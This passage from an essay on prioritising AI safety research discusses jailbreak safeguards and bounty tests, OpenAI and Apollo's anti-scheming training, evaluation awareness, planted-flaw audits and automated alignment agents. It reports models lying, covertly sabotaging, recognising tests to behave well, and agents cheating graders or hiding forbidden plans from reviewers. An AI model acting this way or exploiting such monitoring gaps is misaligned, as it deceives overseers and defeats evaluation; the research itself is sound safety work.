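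A fall in the number of attacks would be the most direct evidence that a safeguard works, but attempts at mass killing are too rare for a fall to be detected reliably. Suppose there would be one AI-assisted attempt every ten years on average, and a safeguard halves that rate. The chance of no attempts in five years would be about 61% without the safeguard and 78% with it, so five years without an attempt would be very weak evidence that the safeguard had worked. A randomised laboratory trial of novices with and without AI help comes closer to measuring uplift, but it does not measure the number of attacks.

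Paid testers may also be a poor guide to what real attackers can do. In some ways the testers' task is easier. In Anthropic's demonstration, participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas an attacker would have to try out the instructions. The company also left its classifiers unchanged throughout, though in ordinary use it could investigate people who repeatedly set them off. But the first bounty paid out once an answer reached half the detail of an unguarded model's, so testers had little reason to look for anything better, while a well-funded group might go on for longer. Sharma and colleagues also found that their most successful testers mainly exploited the grading, for instance by collecting points for very long answers, so some of the recorded failures probably overstate how much useful help the model gave.

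The programmer Simon Willison objected to the goal of the first test because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. This seems right for an attacker who already has some training and is stuck on one or two steps. Sharma and colleagues did report partial successes. Testers got a sufficiently detailed answer to the easiest question in over 30 reports, but to the hardest in only four. A company could therefore make the same safeguard look much better or worse by choosing different questions.

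*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) points out that tests of a safeguarded model give only a lower bound on the harm an attacker could do, because nobody can try every possible attack. The paper recommends that companies also report what the model can do without its safeguards, so that governments know how much harm is possible if someone gets past them.

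### The criticism of jailbreak papers

A number that researchers can measure quickly also attracts people who mainly want to improve the number. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, an April 2025 essay, the AI security researcher Javier Rando argued that this had happened to academic work on jailbreaks. He compared the field to ImageNet, an image-recognition contest in which teams competed for higher scores. He wrote that papers kept exploiting known weaknesses with slightly different attacks and reporting success rates perhaps 5% higher, on models that everyone knew were vulnerable. Researchers learned little from this about why safeguards fail. Other researchers had little use for the new attacks either, and still tested robustness with one of the early automated attacks instead of its slightly better successors.

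Rando thought software security had managed this better. According to *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, an early paper described how to exploit the buffer overflow, a common flaw in how programs handle memory, and researchers did not follow it with hundreds of papers on minor variants. The important later work found fundamentally new kinds of attack or built defences.

The version on ICLR Blogposts, a site connected with a machine-learning conference, includes objections that Rando had heard from colleagues. Some said that minor papers bring people into the field and build knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. He largely agreed, but wanted those people to work on more promising problems where possible. Others said that commercial systems were getting harder to break. He accepted this too, but thought most of the progress came from closed systems with many components, which outsiders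 find hard to evaluate. Rando relied on his own reading of the literature and did not count the low-value papers, so his claim about "most" papers is an informed opinion.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, question how success is measured. "Harmful" has no exact definition, so researchers often ask another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. A defence that resembles the judge can then get a nearly perfect score while making the same mistakes as the judge. The paper also reports barely any improvement against the strongest attacks, although developers may be blocking more attacks on average than before.

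Some of this applies to Anthropic, which used a prompted version of Claude as the grader in its public demonstration. The company found that rerunning an improved grader would have changed only 0.26% of the outcomes, but that comparison would not reveal mistakes both graders made. The 95% block rate from 2025 is likewise an average over generated attacks, and a terrorist needs only one method that works. The bounty programmes are a better test of the worst case because they pay people to search for such a method.

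Rando's main criticism largely doesn't apply to the classifier work, since the researchers used the attacks they found to build a better defence and measured its drawbacks. A doctoral student who raises an attack's success rate from 80% to 85% gets feedback just as quickly, but may make nobody safer. Quick feedback is therefore a reason to choose a misuse project only if a better score would lead someone to improve a safeguard. Rando advised researchers to avoid new jailbreaks by default and work on the larger problem of making models behave as people want, which includes misalignment.

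## Training against scheming: research with unreliable feedback

When someone gets past a classifier, the result is a forbidden answer that anyone can read, but misalignment may leave no such record because a misaligned model might scheme, that is, hide the aims it is pursuing. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study of whether training can remove this behaviour. The training cut the measured rate about thirtyfold, but the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use.

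### The training and its results

Today's models seldom hold to one aim across many situations, so the researchers counted something simpler, covert actions. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines these as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. The researchers worked with o3 and o4-mini, two OpenAI models already on the market that reason in writing before they answer.

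In *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn (2025), described the training. The researchers wrote a page or less of principles, the first of which forbade covert actions and strategic deception. They gave the model these principles along with tasks that it could finish only by secretly breaking a rule. The right response was to refuse and tell someone. They kept the attempts in which the model acted openly and reasoned from the principles, then trained it to reproduce those attempts without being shown the principles.

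The last step was reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a reward for good results. The researchers scored only the model's actions, because a model scored on its reasoning may learn to write whatever the grader rewards. They also mixed in nearly identical tasks with an honest solution, so the model could not succeed by refusing every task.

The models were trained on one narrow kind of covert action but tested much more broadly, on 26 evaluations and more than 180 scenarios that other researchers had built separately. The tests covered sabotage, deliberate underperformance and misstatement of facts, among other behaviors. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. People read the reasoning behind every flagged case and counted only those where the model plainly meant to deceive. Hobbhahn said a looser count would roughly double the figures.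 In some of the remaining failures, the model cited the rule against lying and then lied, and in a few it invented a rule that it should lie.

### Two explanations for a lower rate

A model may do better on these tests because it has stopped deceiving people, or because it has learned to recognise tests of honesty (evaluation awareness) and behave well during them. Either change would carry over from the training tasks to the 26 evaluations, but good behaviour that depends on recognising a test may not last in real use. Developers normally keep adjusting a model until the unwanted output disappears, but OpenAI points out that this result is ambiguous when the unwanted output is scheming.

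There was some sign that the models behaved better because they recognized the tests. After the training, both models stated in about 5% of cases that they were in a test of their honesty or alignment, at least double o3's rate before the training. This stated recognition could account for at most about 5 of the 12.6 percentage points by which o3's rate of covert actions fell, even if every one of those cases would otherwise have ended in a covert action. But the models may also have recognized tests without saying so, which the 5% figure would not capture.

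The researchers edited the models' reasoning to check whether recognising a test affected behaviour. When they removed mentions of a test and let the model continue, covert actions rose from 13% to 24%. When they added mentions to reasoning that had none, covert actions fell from 24% to 18%. Thinking about tests therefore reduced covert actions, though it was clearly not the only influence. The effect may not be general. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are in a test.

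OpenAI also tried the training on conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, where deception roughly halved, from 31.4% to 14.2%. The company measured this differently and did not fully understand why the fall was smaller. Still, a smaller fall would be expected if part of the thirtyfold improvement came from recognising tests.

The largest rise in evaluation awareness came from training unrelated to safety. During one stage of o3's original training, which used reinforcement learning to make the model more capable, the share of alignment tests in which it said it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, March 2026) returned to this run. The share stayed at zero on tests of ability, and the model did not get significantly better at telling real transcripts from test transcripts when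 asked. The training seems to have made it more inclined to think about tests without making it better at spotting them.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 soon went further, stating in 54% of Apollo's cases that it was in a test, even on the strictest measure. Hobbhahn said he could no longer trust its results. Forkast reports that Apollo has since found lower rates, 43% in a version of GPT-5.5 and 16% in GPT-5.6 Sol. That fall is ambiguous too, since the newer models may think about tests less often or may only write about them less often.

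### Attempts to tell the explanations apart

In the 2025 study, the researchers also gave o4-mini a hidden aim. They trained it to sabotage GPT-5 in secret, checked that it did so whenever it had the chance, and then applied the anti-scheming training. The model became significantly less likely to sabotage GPT-5. When it still did, it tended to act openly, and sometimes emailed people to tell them. The researchers still found cases of secret sabotage, but the training had evidently weakened the aim as well as its outward signs. A recently planted aim may be easier to remove than one that a model has acquired over a long training run.

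OpenAI's 2026 follow-up shows how hard it is to interpret even a very large improvement. OpenAI studied what it calls metagaming, a broader habit than evaluation awareness, in which a model reasons about how somebody outside the scenario will score or oversee it. In a test that puts the model under pressure to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% of cases to 2.7% between the end of capability training and the release of o3, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya wrote that the model might have learned to act well for the right reasons or might have stopped writing such thoughts down, and that they were still working on a way to tell which. In another test, where a high score would have consequences that the model might not want, both metagaming and misaligned actions became more common.

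In July 2026 the two organisations published a method for detecting reward-seeking that does not depend on what the model writes. When the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model seeking the grader's approval behaves exactly like one pursuing the intended goal. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) therefore makes the two goals conflict. The researchers train two copies of a model on different sets of invented papers, news articles and textbooks. One set implies that graders prefer a certain behaviour, the other implies the opposite, and both copies then get the same task. If they behave alike, the grader's supposed preference matters little to the model. If each does what it believes the grader prefers, the model is seeking reward. According to OpenAI, simply telling the model what graders prefer would be less reliable, because models can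 be suspicious of such claims.

The researchers applied this to successive versions of o3 from its capability training. According to the summary in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), models increasingly favour the grader's preferences over users' instructions, or over the stated preferences of OpenAI's leadership, as reinforcement learning goes on.

This follow-up seems the most useful because the two explanations predict different results, and the researchers can see which one occurs. It works only if the invented documents change what the model believes. It also cannot show why a model seeks reward. A model that seeks reward for its own sake would follow the grader, and so would a more dangerous model that seeks it to protect some other aim.

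### Why feedback on scheming is scarce

The failure that worries researchers most would occur in systems more capable than today's. In 2025 OpenAI had no evidence that its released models could suddenly begin seriously harmful scheming. Researchers therefore use covert actions in tasks of five or ten steps as a proxy for plans that a future system might follow for months, though the proxy may be a poor guide. A research note listed in Apollo Research's *Scheming research* found that the organisation's tests for precursors of scheming had limited power to predict the results of its tests for scheming itself.

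A scheming model would also try to pass any test it was given. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues formally that if a model's behaviour depends on anything that tends to accompany a test, a finite number of tests cannot establish how it behaves elsewhere. The practical effect depends on what share of tests the model recognises. Suppose a scheming model behaves well in every test it recognises and misbehaves in half of the others. If it recognises 80% of tests, it misbehaves in 10% of them, and a hundred independent tests will almost certainly expose it. If it recognises 99%, it misbehaves in only 0.5% and has about a 61% chance of passing all hundred (0.995^100). Tests can therefore stay informative for a long time as models get better at recognising them, then lose most of their value quite quickly.

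One outside evaluator has already declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* recounts.

Finally, the worst failures may not allow a second attempt, unlike a jailbreak found in testing. A system able to take over the computers it runs on, or to corrupt the training of its successor, might prevent its developer from correcting it. This is a good reason to want methods that work the first time, but only in extreme cases. Smaller failures, such as a model sabotaging a single experiment, may come first, and developers can retrain the model if somebody notices.

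### Planted flaws and realistic tests

Researchers can get quicker feedback by building models with a known flaw and testing whether their methods find it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models, mostly to compare tools for finding hidden behaviour. They chose 14 flaws, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. They trained each flaw into models in two ways, using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, and used two methods to train the models not to admit the flaw.

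An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses at its flaw. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the flawed model to continue, raised this to 58%. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity did less well, and one meant to make the model more honest reduced the success rate to 22.3%.

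Because Sheshadri and colleagues knew the right answer in every case, they could measure which tools helped, much as Anthropic could with its classifiers. The weakness of the method is that the results depend heavily on how the flaw was trained into the model. The best tool succeeded over 80% of the time on models trained on documents, but its advantage largely disappeared on models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confession. Nobody knows which of these a naturally scheming model would resemble. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) tries to narrow the gap between artificial and natural scheming. Earlier researchers had often told their models that a task conflicted with the model's goal. Here, training rewards the model for following a mundane business rule that conflicts with its goal, and nobody points out the conflict.

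Researchers can also make tests more realistic. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, simulated the work of a research assistant inside an AI company and gave four models chances to sabotage safety research. They found no sabotage. When the simulation used ordinary coding tasks, even the best model could tell it from real use only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models could more easily tell that the sabotage scenarios were simulated. Souly and colleagues think this may be unavoidable, because models probably do not get such high-stakes work in real use yet. They add that models would also be suspicious if companies assigned them this work for real, so the test might still be a reasonable guide. But the test could miss a model that would sabotage research only when it was highly confident of not being caught.

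In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues use past conversations with an older OpenAI model instead of invented scenarios. They remove identifying details and have the new model write the next reply. In a study of GPT-5.4, they looked at unwanted behaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release. The method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for tests built from challenging prompts. This is good feedback on common failures but much weaker evidence about scheming, because a model seldom has much to gain by scheming in an ordinary conversation.

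Common failures are also worth studying, and present models have plenty of them. Nearly a third of o3's answers in OpenAI's chat test were deceptive before the training, and Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes a model that made up earnings figures when it could not find them. Researchers can measure whether they have reduced this sort of dishonesty. It is still unclear whether the same method would work on a model that was trying to hide something.

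### Whether to wait for better feedback

The case for waiting is that the same effort may achieve more later. Researchers may be able to study scheming itself rather than stand-ins for it, and by then AI systems may do much of the work of fixing known failures. Some of what researchers learn from o3 will probably not apply to its successors. Training against a poor measure could even make matters worse if it taught a model to pass the test without changing its aims.

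This assumes that feedback improves with time. Hobbhahn (2025) gives reasons to doubt this in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, where he said that good tests already took much longer to build because the builders have to convince the model that it is not being tested. In his earlier talk, he said that no test stays realistic forever, since a smarter model will see through it. Classifier research has less of this problem, because a forbidden answer will be as easy to recognise next year as it is now.

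Research that depends on reading a model's reasoning may also become harder. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Hobbhahn, calls the present "a uniquely valuable research window". o3's reasoning is full of odd words and at its longest was about as long as *Macbeth*, but people can still read it, and the editing experiments depended on that. OpenAI is using such written reasoning, while it is still clear enough, to check other ways of detecting metagaming.

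Scarce feedback is therefore a reason to choose projects carefully, but only a weak reason to postpone research on scheming. If a team trains a model not to scheme and reports a lower rate of scheming on tests the model may recognise, it has learned little and might well do more good working on safeguards. Finding a way to tell honest behaviour from test-taking would make every later result more informative, including any that AI researchers produce, since they will also need a reliable measure of success. This method has to exist before the training it will be used to judge, so postponing work on it delays that training too.

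Some of this research requires access more than new science. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make: training did not reward the model for subverting its developer, strong tests found no tendency to do so, the model never tried it during the company's own use, and monitors would have noticed reasoning about it. Tests of the finished model bear mainly on the second claim. Evidence for the others comes from inside the company, often months before release.

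In November 2026 Apollo Research announced that six of its staff would work within OpenAI for four months, or two person-years in total, to look for such evidence. They would have the right to explain publicly what limits the company had placed on them. Even if the team finds no subversion, it should learn which of the four claims an outsider can check and what access that requires.

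## Nate Soares's model of research that cannot be hurried

Waiting for better feedback does more harm if part of the research takes many years however many people work on it. Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in AI alignment, argued in 2022 that this is true of alignment research. He thought the field would run short of serial time, the calendar time research needs because each step depends on the one before.

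Soares was answering researchers who admitted that their work made AI systems more capable but said it did good on balance because it helped alignment even more. He thought they were adding up researcher-years when the field would run out of calendar years first. He was not writing about misuse, but the same objection applies to anyone who proposes to work on misuse now and catch up on alignment later with a larger staff.

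### The toy model

Soares supposes that aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time, so 180 people could finish them in five years. He thought it would more realistically take 1,800 people ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. The other 100 person-years divide into four pieces that take 25 consecutive years each. Four people can work on these at the same time, but nobody can finish any of them sooner.

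The time the whole field needs is therefore at least the larger of two numbers:

time needed ≥ max(longest chain of steps, total person-years ÷ number of people)

If everybody works well, 40 people are enough. Four take the long pieces, the other 36 do five short pieces each, and they all finish after 25 years. Eighty people would also need 25 years.

Now suppose AGI is 26 years away, so the 40 people would finish with a year to spare. If somebody's discoveries bring AGI two years closer, only 24 years remain, and the long pieces will still need another year of work when AGI arrives. This is true even if the same discoveries complete all 900 person-years of the other research, and it would be true with a million researchers. Starting the long pieces two years late has the same effect, so the model is relevant to deciding which research to start first.

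Losing two years matters this much only because the example leaves one year to spare. With 40 years left, losing two would do no harm, and with 20 left the research would already be too late. One commenter asked Soares how large the effect was compared with the other effects of AI research. For a rough answer, suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in any year between 10 and 50 years from now. Bringing it two years closer changes the outcome only if it would have arrived between years 25 and 27, which has a 5% chance. A 5% chance is large if the outcome is a catastrophe, but the 26-year example makes it look like a certainty.

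### Which research is serial

Soares's main examples of serial work are theoretical. Researchers may need an understanding of minds and optimisation that nobody has yet, and they may have to find the right concepts before they can state the problem properly. He compared this to Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, which both took somebody years of rethinking the basic ideas. He also thought that fields often build on slightly wrong ideas until a new generation knows enough to see the problem and is young enough to approach it differently. If alignment needs three rounds of this kind of correction, five years won't be enough, however many people join.

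His clearest example of parallel work is studying how an AI system behaves, because many people can make observations at once. Most alignment research falls somewhere between parallel and serial, and in his view it is more parallel the closer it stays to observing present systems. By this rule, most tests for scheming are parallel work, since one team can build models with planted flaws while another simulates an AI company. The need for lead time is therefore a reason to start some kinds of alignment research early, mostly theory, but a much weaker reason to start the rest early.

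The numbers in the model are invented, and the historical examples are among the hardest intellectual achievements. Even so, general relativity took Einstein about eight years, from 1907 to 1915, well short of 25. Alignment may also not need a deep theory. Steam engines worked for about a century before anyone had a theory of how efficient they could be. People improved them by trial and error, though boilers exploded along the way. Whether alignment can proceed this way depends a good deal on whether the early failures are small enough to learn from.

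The economist Phil Trammell has since argued, in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), that research in general has a serial part. He gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times. But a sufficiently accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. How much of a job is serial therefore depends partly on the tools, and Soares's fixed 25 years doesn't account for this.

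Trammell adds that hardly anyone has studied how far AI research can be divided up. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period, to find the size at which extra agents stop helping. Such an experiment would be less informative about the theoretical part of alignment, where much of the work is finding out what the problem is.

A milder assumption about extra staff gives a very different result. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland assume that an AI company's useful labour grows as the 0.7th power of headcount between 800 and 4,000 employees, and only as the 0.3rd power between 4,000 and 200,000. At the second rate, fifty times as many people do about 3.2 times as much work (50^0.3). A field that had to fit 25 years of work into 24 would need to go about 4% faster, which would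 take about 15% more people at this rate. In Soares's model, no number of people would be enough. The exponents are guesses about AI companies rather than measurements of alignment research, but they show how much depends on whether extra people help a little with the slowest part or not at all.

### Whether alignment researchers stack

Soares also claims that alignment researchers do not seem to "stack". If they did, a team four times as large would finish in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, a skilled newcomer with a promising idea usually pursues a new direction rather than speeding up existing work.

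If this is right, more researchers are still useful because they can make more attempts. Twenty independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, have about a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^20). But each attempt still takes just as long, so hiring more people cannot make up for starting too late.

The failure to stack may partly reflect how few researchers there were. A commenter who had worked in academia guessed that two competent researchers interested in the same topic have between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 200 chance of being a good match, meaning that they see new problems similarly and get on well enough to make each other more productive. Ten researchers make 45 pairs, which would probably include no match. A hundred make 4,950 pairs, which would include roughly 5 to 25 matches, provided those people could find each other. If the guess is roughly right, enlarging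 the field early could speed up even its serial work.

### A chain whose next step is unknown

Some researchers are already doing the kind of work that Soares had in mind. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, John Wentworth (2025) sets out to understand how minds form concepts, well enough to find a good aim among an AI system's own concepts and direct the system towards it. He hopes that many concepts are natural, meaning that very different minds would arrive at them. His simplest example is a box of gas. Collisions between molecules quickly magnify any error in an observer's knowledge of them, so only a few quantities, such as the total energy and the number of molecules, remain useful for prediction. This would be as true for an alien or a superintelligence as for a human.

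Wentworth spent most of 2023 and 2024 on natural latents, a mathematical description of this sort of information. He regards them as a major foothold, arguably the only rigorous one so far. By his 2025 update, his main task was to find the next foothold, and he did not know what it would look like. Soares could stipulate 25 years for such research, but its actual length is very hard to estimate when the researcher does not know the next step.

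Wentworth's experience mostly supports Soares on stacking. In *The Plan*, the first version of his plan, Wentworth gave it a better than even chance of working in time, with a median of perhaps 10 to 15 years until AGI. He later put the chance of a good outcome below 50%, because he had largely given up hope that the field would settle on a shared approach and speed up. But he estimates that one collaborator, David, made him about three times as productive. A well-matched collaborator can evidently save a lot of time, even if most newcomers save none.

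A commenter on the 2025 update doubted that natural latents were much progress, because Wentworth had gone almost straight from a few examples to a general theory. If the commenter is right, two years of work may have gone into the wrong first step.

### Toby Ord's case for waiting

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, had called this danger nearsightedness in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. Someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safe may later learn that another risk was greater, or that a different part of the AI problem mattered more. Mainstream researchers might have done the work anyway, or better tools might have made it much easier. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

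He thought some other work was worth more if people did it early, including choosing a direction, acquiring skills and increasing the number of people who might help. He suggested that an hour spent on growth or on choosing a better direction could be worth ten times as much early on as later. He also thought some early research was useful for learning whether a risk was credible and for winning enough academic respect to attract others.

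Ord recognised serial depth as a reason to start early. Builders must finish the structure of one storey of a skyscraper before they begin the next, and deep research may likewise require a long series of stages. But he was less certain of this factor than of any other. He did not know how many years ahead the work had to begin, and the examples he knew from business covered a couple of years at most.

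His advice also depended on having decades to learn what to work on. He took surveys of experts to suggest that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. In Soares's example, the research takes 25 years and 26 are available, so spending the first ten on other things would leave only 16. Later research may be better aimed, but it is worth nothing if it cannot be finished in time. In that case, it would be better to start now, even on research worth only a tenth as much.

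How long researchers can wait depends on the slack, which is the time left minus the time the longest chain takes. Ord's argument is strong when there is plenty of slack, because researchers can use that time to find out which chain is worth starting. If there is little slack, they have to choose on the evidence they have, and several teams should probably try different approaches.

Diminishing returns also bear on when to work. In reply to Ord, Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued that, all else being equal, people should prefer to work on risks that might come early. Only people working now can prepare for an early risk, while many others will have time to prepare for a late one. He compared safety work for AI arriving within 20 years with work for AI arriving 20 to 70 years away, using a few colleagues' estimates. In his first model, the value of the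 sooner work divided by the value of the later work is:

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 ≈ 3.3

The 0.22 is how likely the early case is relative to the late one. The 1.5 reflects how much better researchers can see what will be useful in the early case, and the 10 is how many times more work the late case will receive in total. A second model assumed that work done now attracts further work later, giving a ratio of 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66, which slightly favours the later problem. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models, and noted that one colleague's estimates could reverse another's conclusion.

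If misuse is the earlier risk, his first model gives a better reason to put it first than the date alone. But the model adds up all the work a problem will ever receive and ignores the order in which people have to do it. If misalignment research includes a long chain of steps that must be done in order, the many people who arrive later cannot finish that slowest part in time. Someone who starts it now is one of the few who can, even if thousands eventually join the field.

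### When lead time favours starting now

Suppose that dangerous misalignment is five years away and that one necessary line of alignment research takes three years. A team could work on misuse for two years, then turn to alignment and finish just in time. If it spent a third year on misuse, it would finish a year late, and adding researchers could not make up the lost time. Work on misuse can therefore come first, but only for a limited time. In practice, the team would be wise to switch before the two years are up, since research usually takes longer than planned and nobody knows the real deadline, as Ord argues in *Broad Timelines*.

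If the research takes eight years, starting today means finishing three years too late. The long lead time is then no longer a reason to start now, unless something else changes. The team can try to gain at least three years by slowing AI development, or it can do work that will finish within five years, such as better monitoring of models that may be misaligned. Safeguards against misuse can also be finished in time, so a very long chain of research steps can strengthen the case for working on them. The remaining hope is to shorten the chain, for instance with AI researchers that work 50 times as fast as people, as Greenblatt and Lifland imagine.

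Slowing AI development and starting the research are more useful together. If the team starts today, a three-year delay is just enough, but if it waits until the five years are up, it will need an eight-year delay. So a chain that looks too long can still be worth starting if there is a fair chance of a delay, but the team should do something else if there is almost no chance of one.

MIRI chose mainly to seek more time. In a poll of most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median estimate was nine years until AGI, 16 years less than Soares's 25-year pieces of research would need. MIRI (2024) wrote in a strategy update that the alignment field was very unlikely to make progress quickly enough. Its first objective became an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans, and it expected to prioritise policy and communications over research. According to MIRI's *April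 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the organisation had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about such an agreement.

The choice follows from MIRI's beliefs about the two lengths of time, but the model is not evidence that a campaign would gain any years. MIRI thought its policy efforts were very unlikely to succeed, though more likely than the other plans it knew of. It continued some alignment research, and one staff member disagreed with the change, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best in the medium to long term. Someone who accepts Soares's whole argument but expects alignment to take five years instead of 25 could reach the opposite conclusion about what to do.

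Lead time can also favour work on misuse. Anthropic can test a change to a classifier within days, but a country that wants to catch an engineered disease early needs laboratories, trained staff and hospitals that report unusual cases. More money speeds some of this up, but people still need years of training before they can run a laboratory or teach others to. Suppose the public-health work takes four years and a serious biological attack becomes possible in five, while alignment research takes three years and is needed in seven. The public-health work has one year of slack and the alignment research has four, so the public-health work should start first. If the alignment research took six and a half years, it would have only six months of slack and should start first, even though the attack would still become possible sooner.

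## Automated alignment researchers as a substitute for early work

If AI systems could do alignment research many times faster than people, even a long chain of research steps might take only months. This suggests an argument for having people work on misuse now and leaving alignment research to the AI systems available in a few years, which would also do it more cheaply.

According to *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, the safety plans of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic treat automated alignment researchers as a first line of defence. Earlier in 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues wrote in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that a shortage of human researchers was holding alignment back. Their agents had outperformed people on one open problem, training a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it.

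### Ten failures with a score

In August 2026 Anthropic published a broader test, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten failures in small open-weight models. Eight were faults in the model's own behavior: deception, hallucination, power seeking, social bias, privacy violations, concealing uncertainty, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants). The other two were jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which a model obeys an instruction hidden in a document or other data. These two usually involve a human attacker, so they belong mostly with misuse.

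Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of published methods, chose one, and described it in writing before seeing any result. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip and received a score. The agents shared their results and code. A monitor rejected any method that copied answers from a stronger model or used the test data.

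Each failure had three to five public tests, or benchmarks. On each one, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the distance to a perfect score the method had covered:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

They combined the shares with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 40%, compared with about 57% for an ordinary average. Any method that left one or more benchmarks no better than before scored zero. They also disqualified methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

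Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark hidden from the agents. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The best evidence of a real change comes from Petri, a tool that stages multi-turn conversations to draw out bad behaviour. Petri played no part in selecting the methods, yet the models behaved better in almost every comparison.

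The study first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Its later title is narrower and fits the results better, because people had already defined each failure in the study and built benchmarks for it.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people to propose methods. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the failures. They had up to eight hours each and produced 30 ideas, which covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while a person cost $150 an hour.

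Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and improve their ideas, which probably made a large difference. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. A researcher who saw such a result would normally change the method and try again, and the agents' runs included about 150 attempts.

Luck also raises the agents' scores, since each is the best of roughly 150 noisy measurements. If the noise had a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of 150 equally good methods would score about 8 points above its true performance. Anthropic's most striking figures are on deception, where agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%, but these compare the agents' best methods with the average of six human proposals. The best human proposal came much closer to Claude's best method, which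 performed 20% better.

In another test, the team started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. All of the agents had read the published literature, though, so this doesn't show that they could do without human ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed one published approach. When the team removed the literature survey from a sycophancy run, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though the comparison used only one run of each kind. The agents mostly refined methods that people had already developed, and they measured the results on benchmarks that people had built. If those people had left alignment until later, the agents would have had far fewer methods and benchmarks to use.

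Anthropic also tried something closer to the eventual plan, in which a weaker model aligns a stronger one. It gave Claude Sonnet 5 about 60 hours to correct all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not gone through most of its alignment training. The best of more than 50 attempts scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. This is impressive for a method that used only about 2,400 training examples. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising for that audit, which covered just the ten failures. The two models were also two points apart on Epoch AI's index of ability, so the result is weak evidence about aligning a much more capable successor.

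Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported method. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, and warns that future models may not.

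### Two research questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave the same model, Opus 4.8, a much less defined task. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a table of data differs from what a model was built to handle. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and rented computers for experiments. A researcher who had worked on the original paper then graded the agent's paper like a conference submission.

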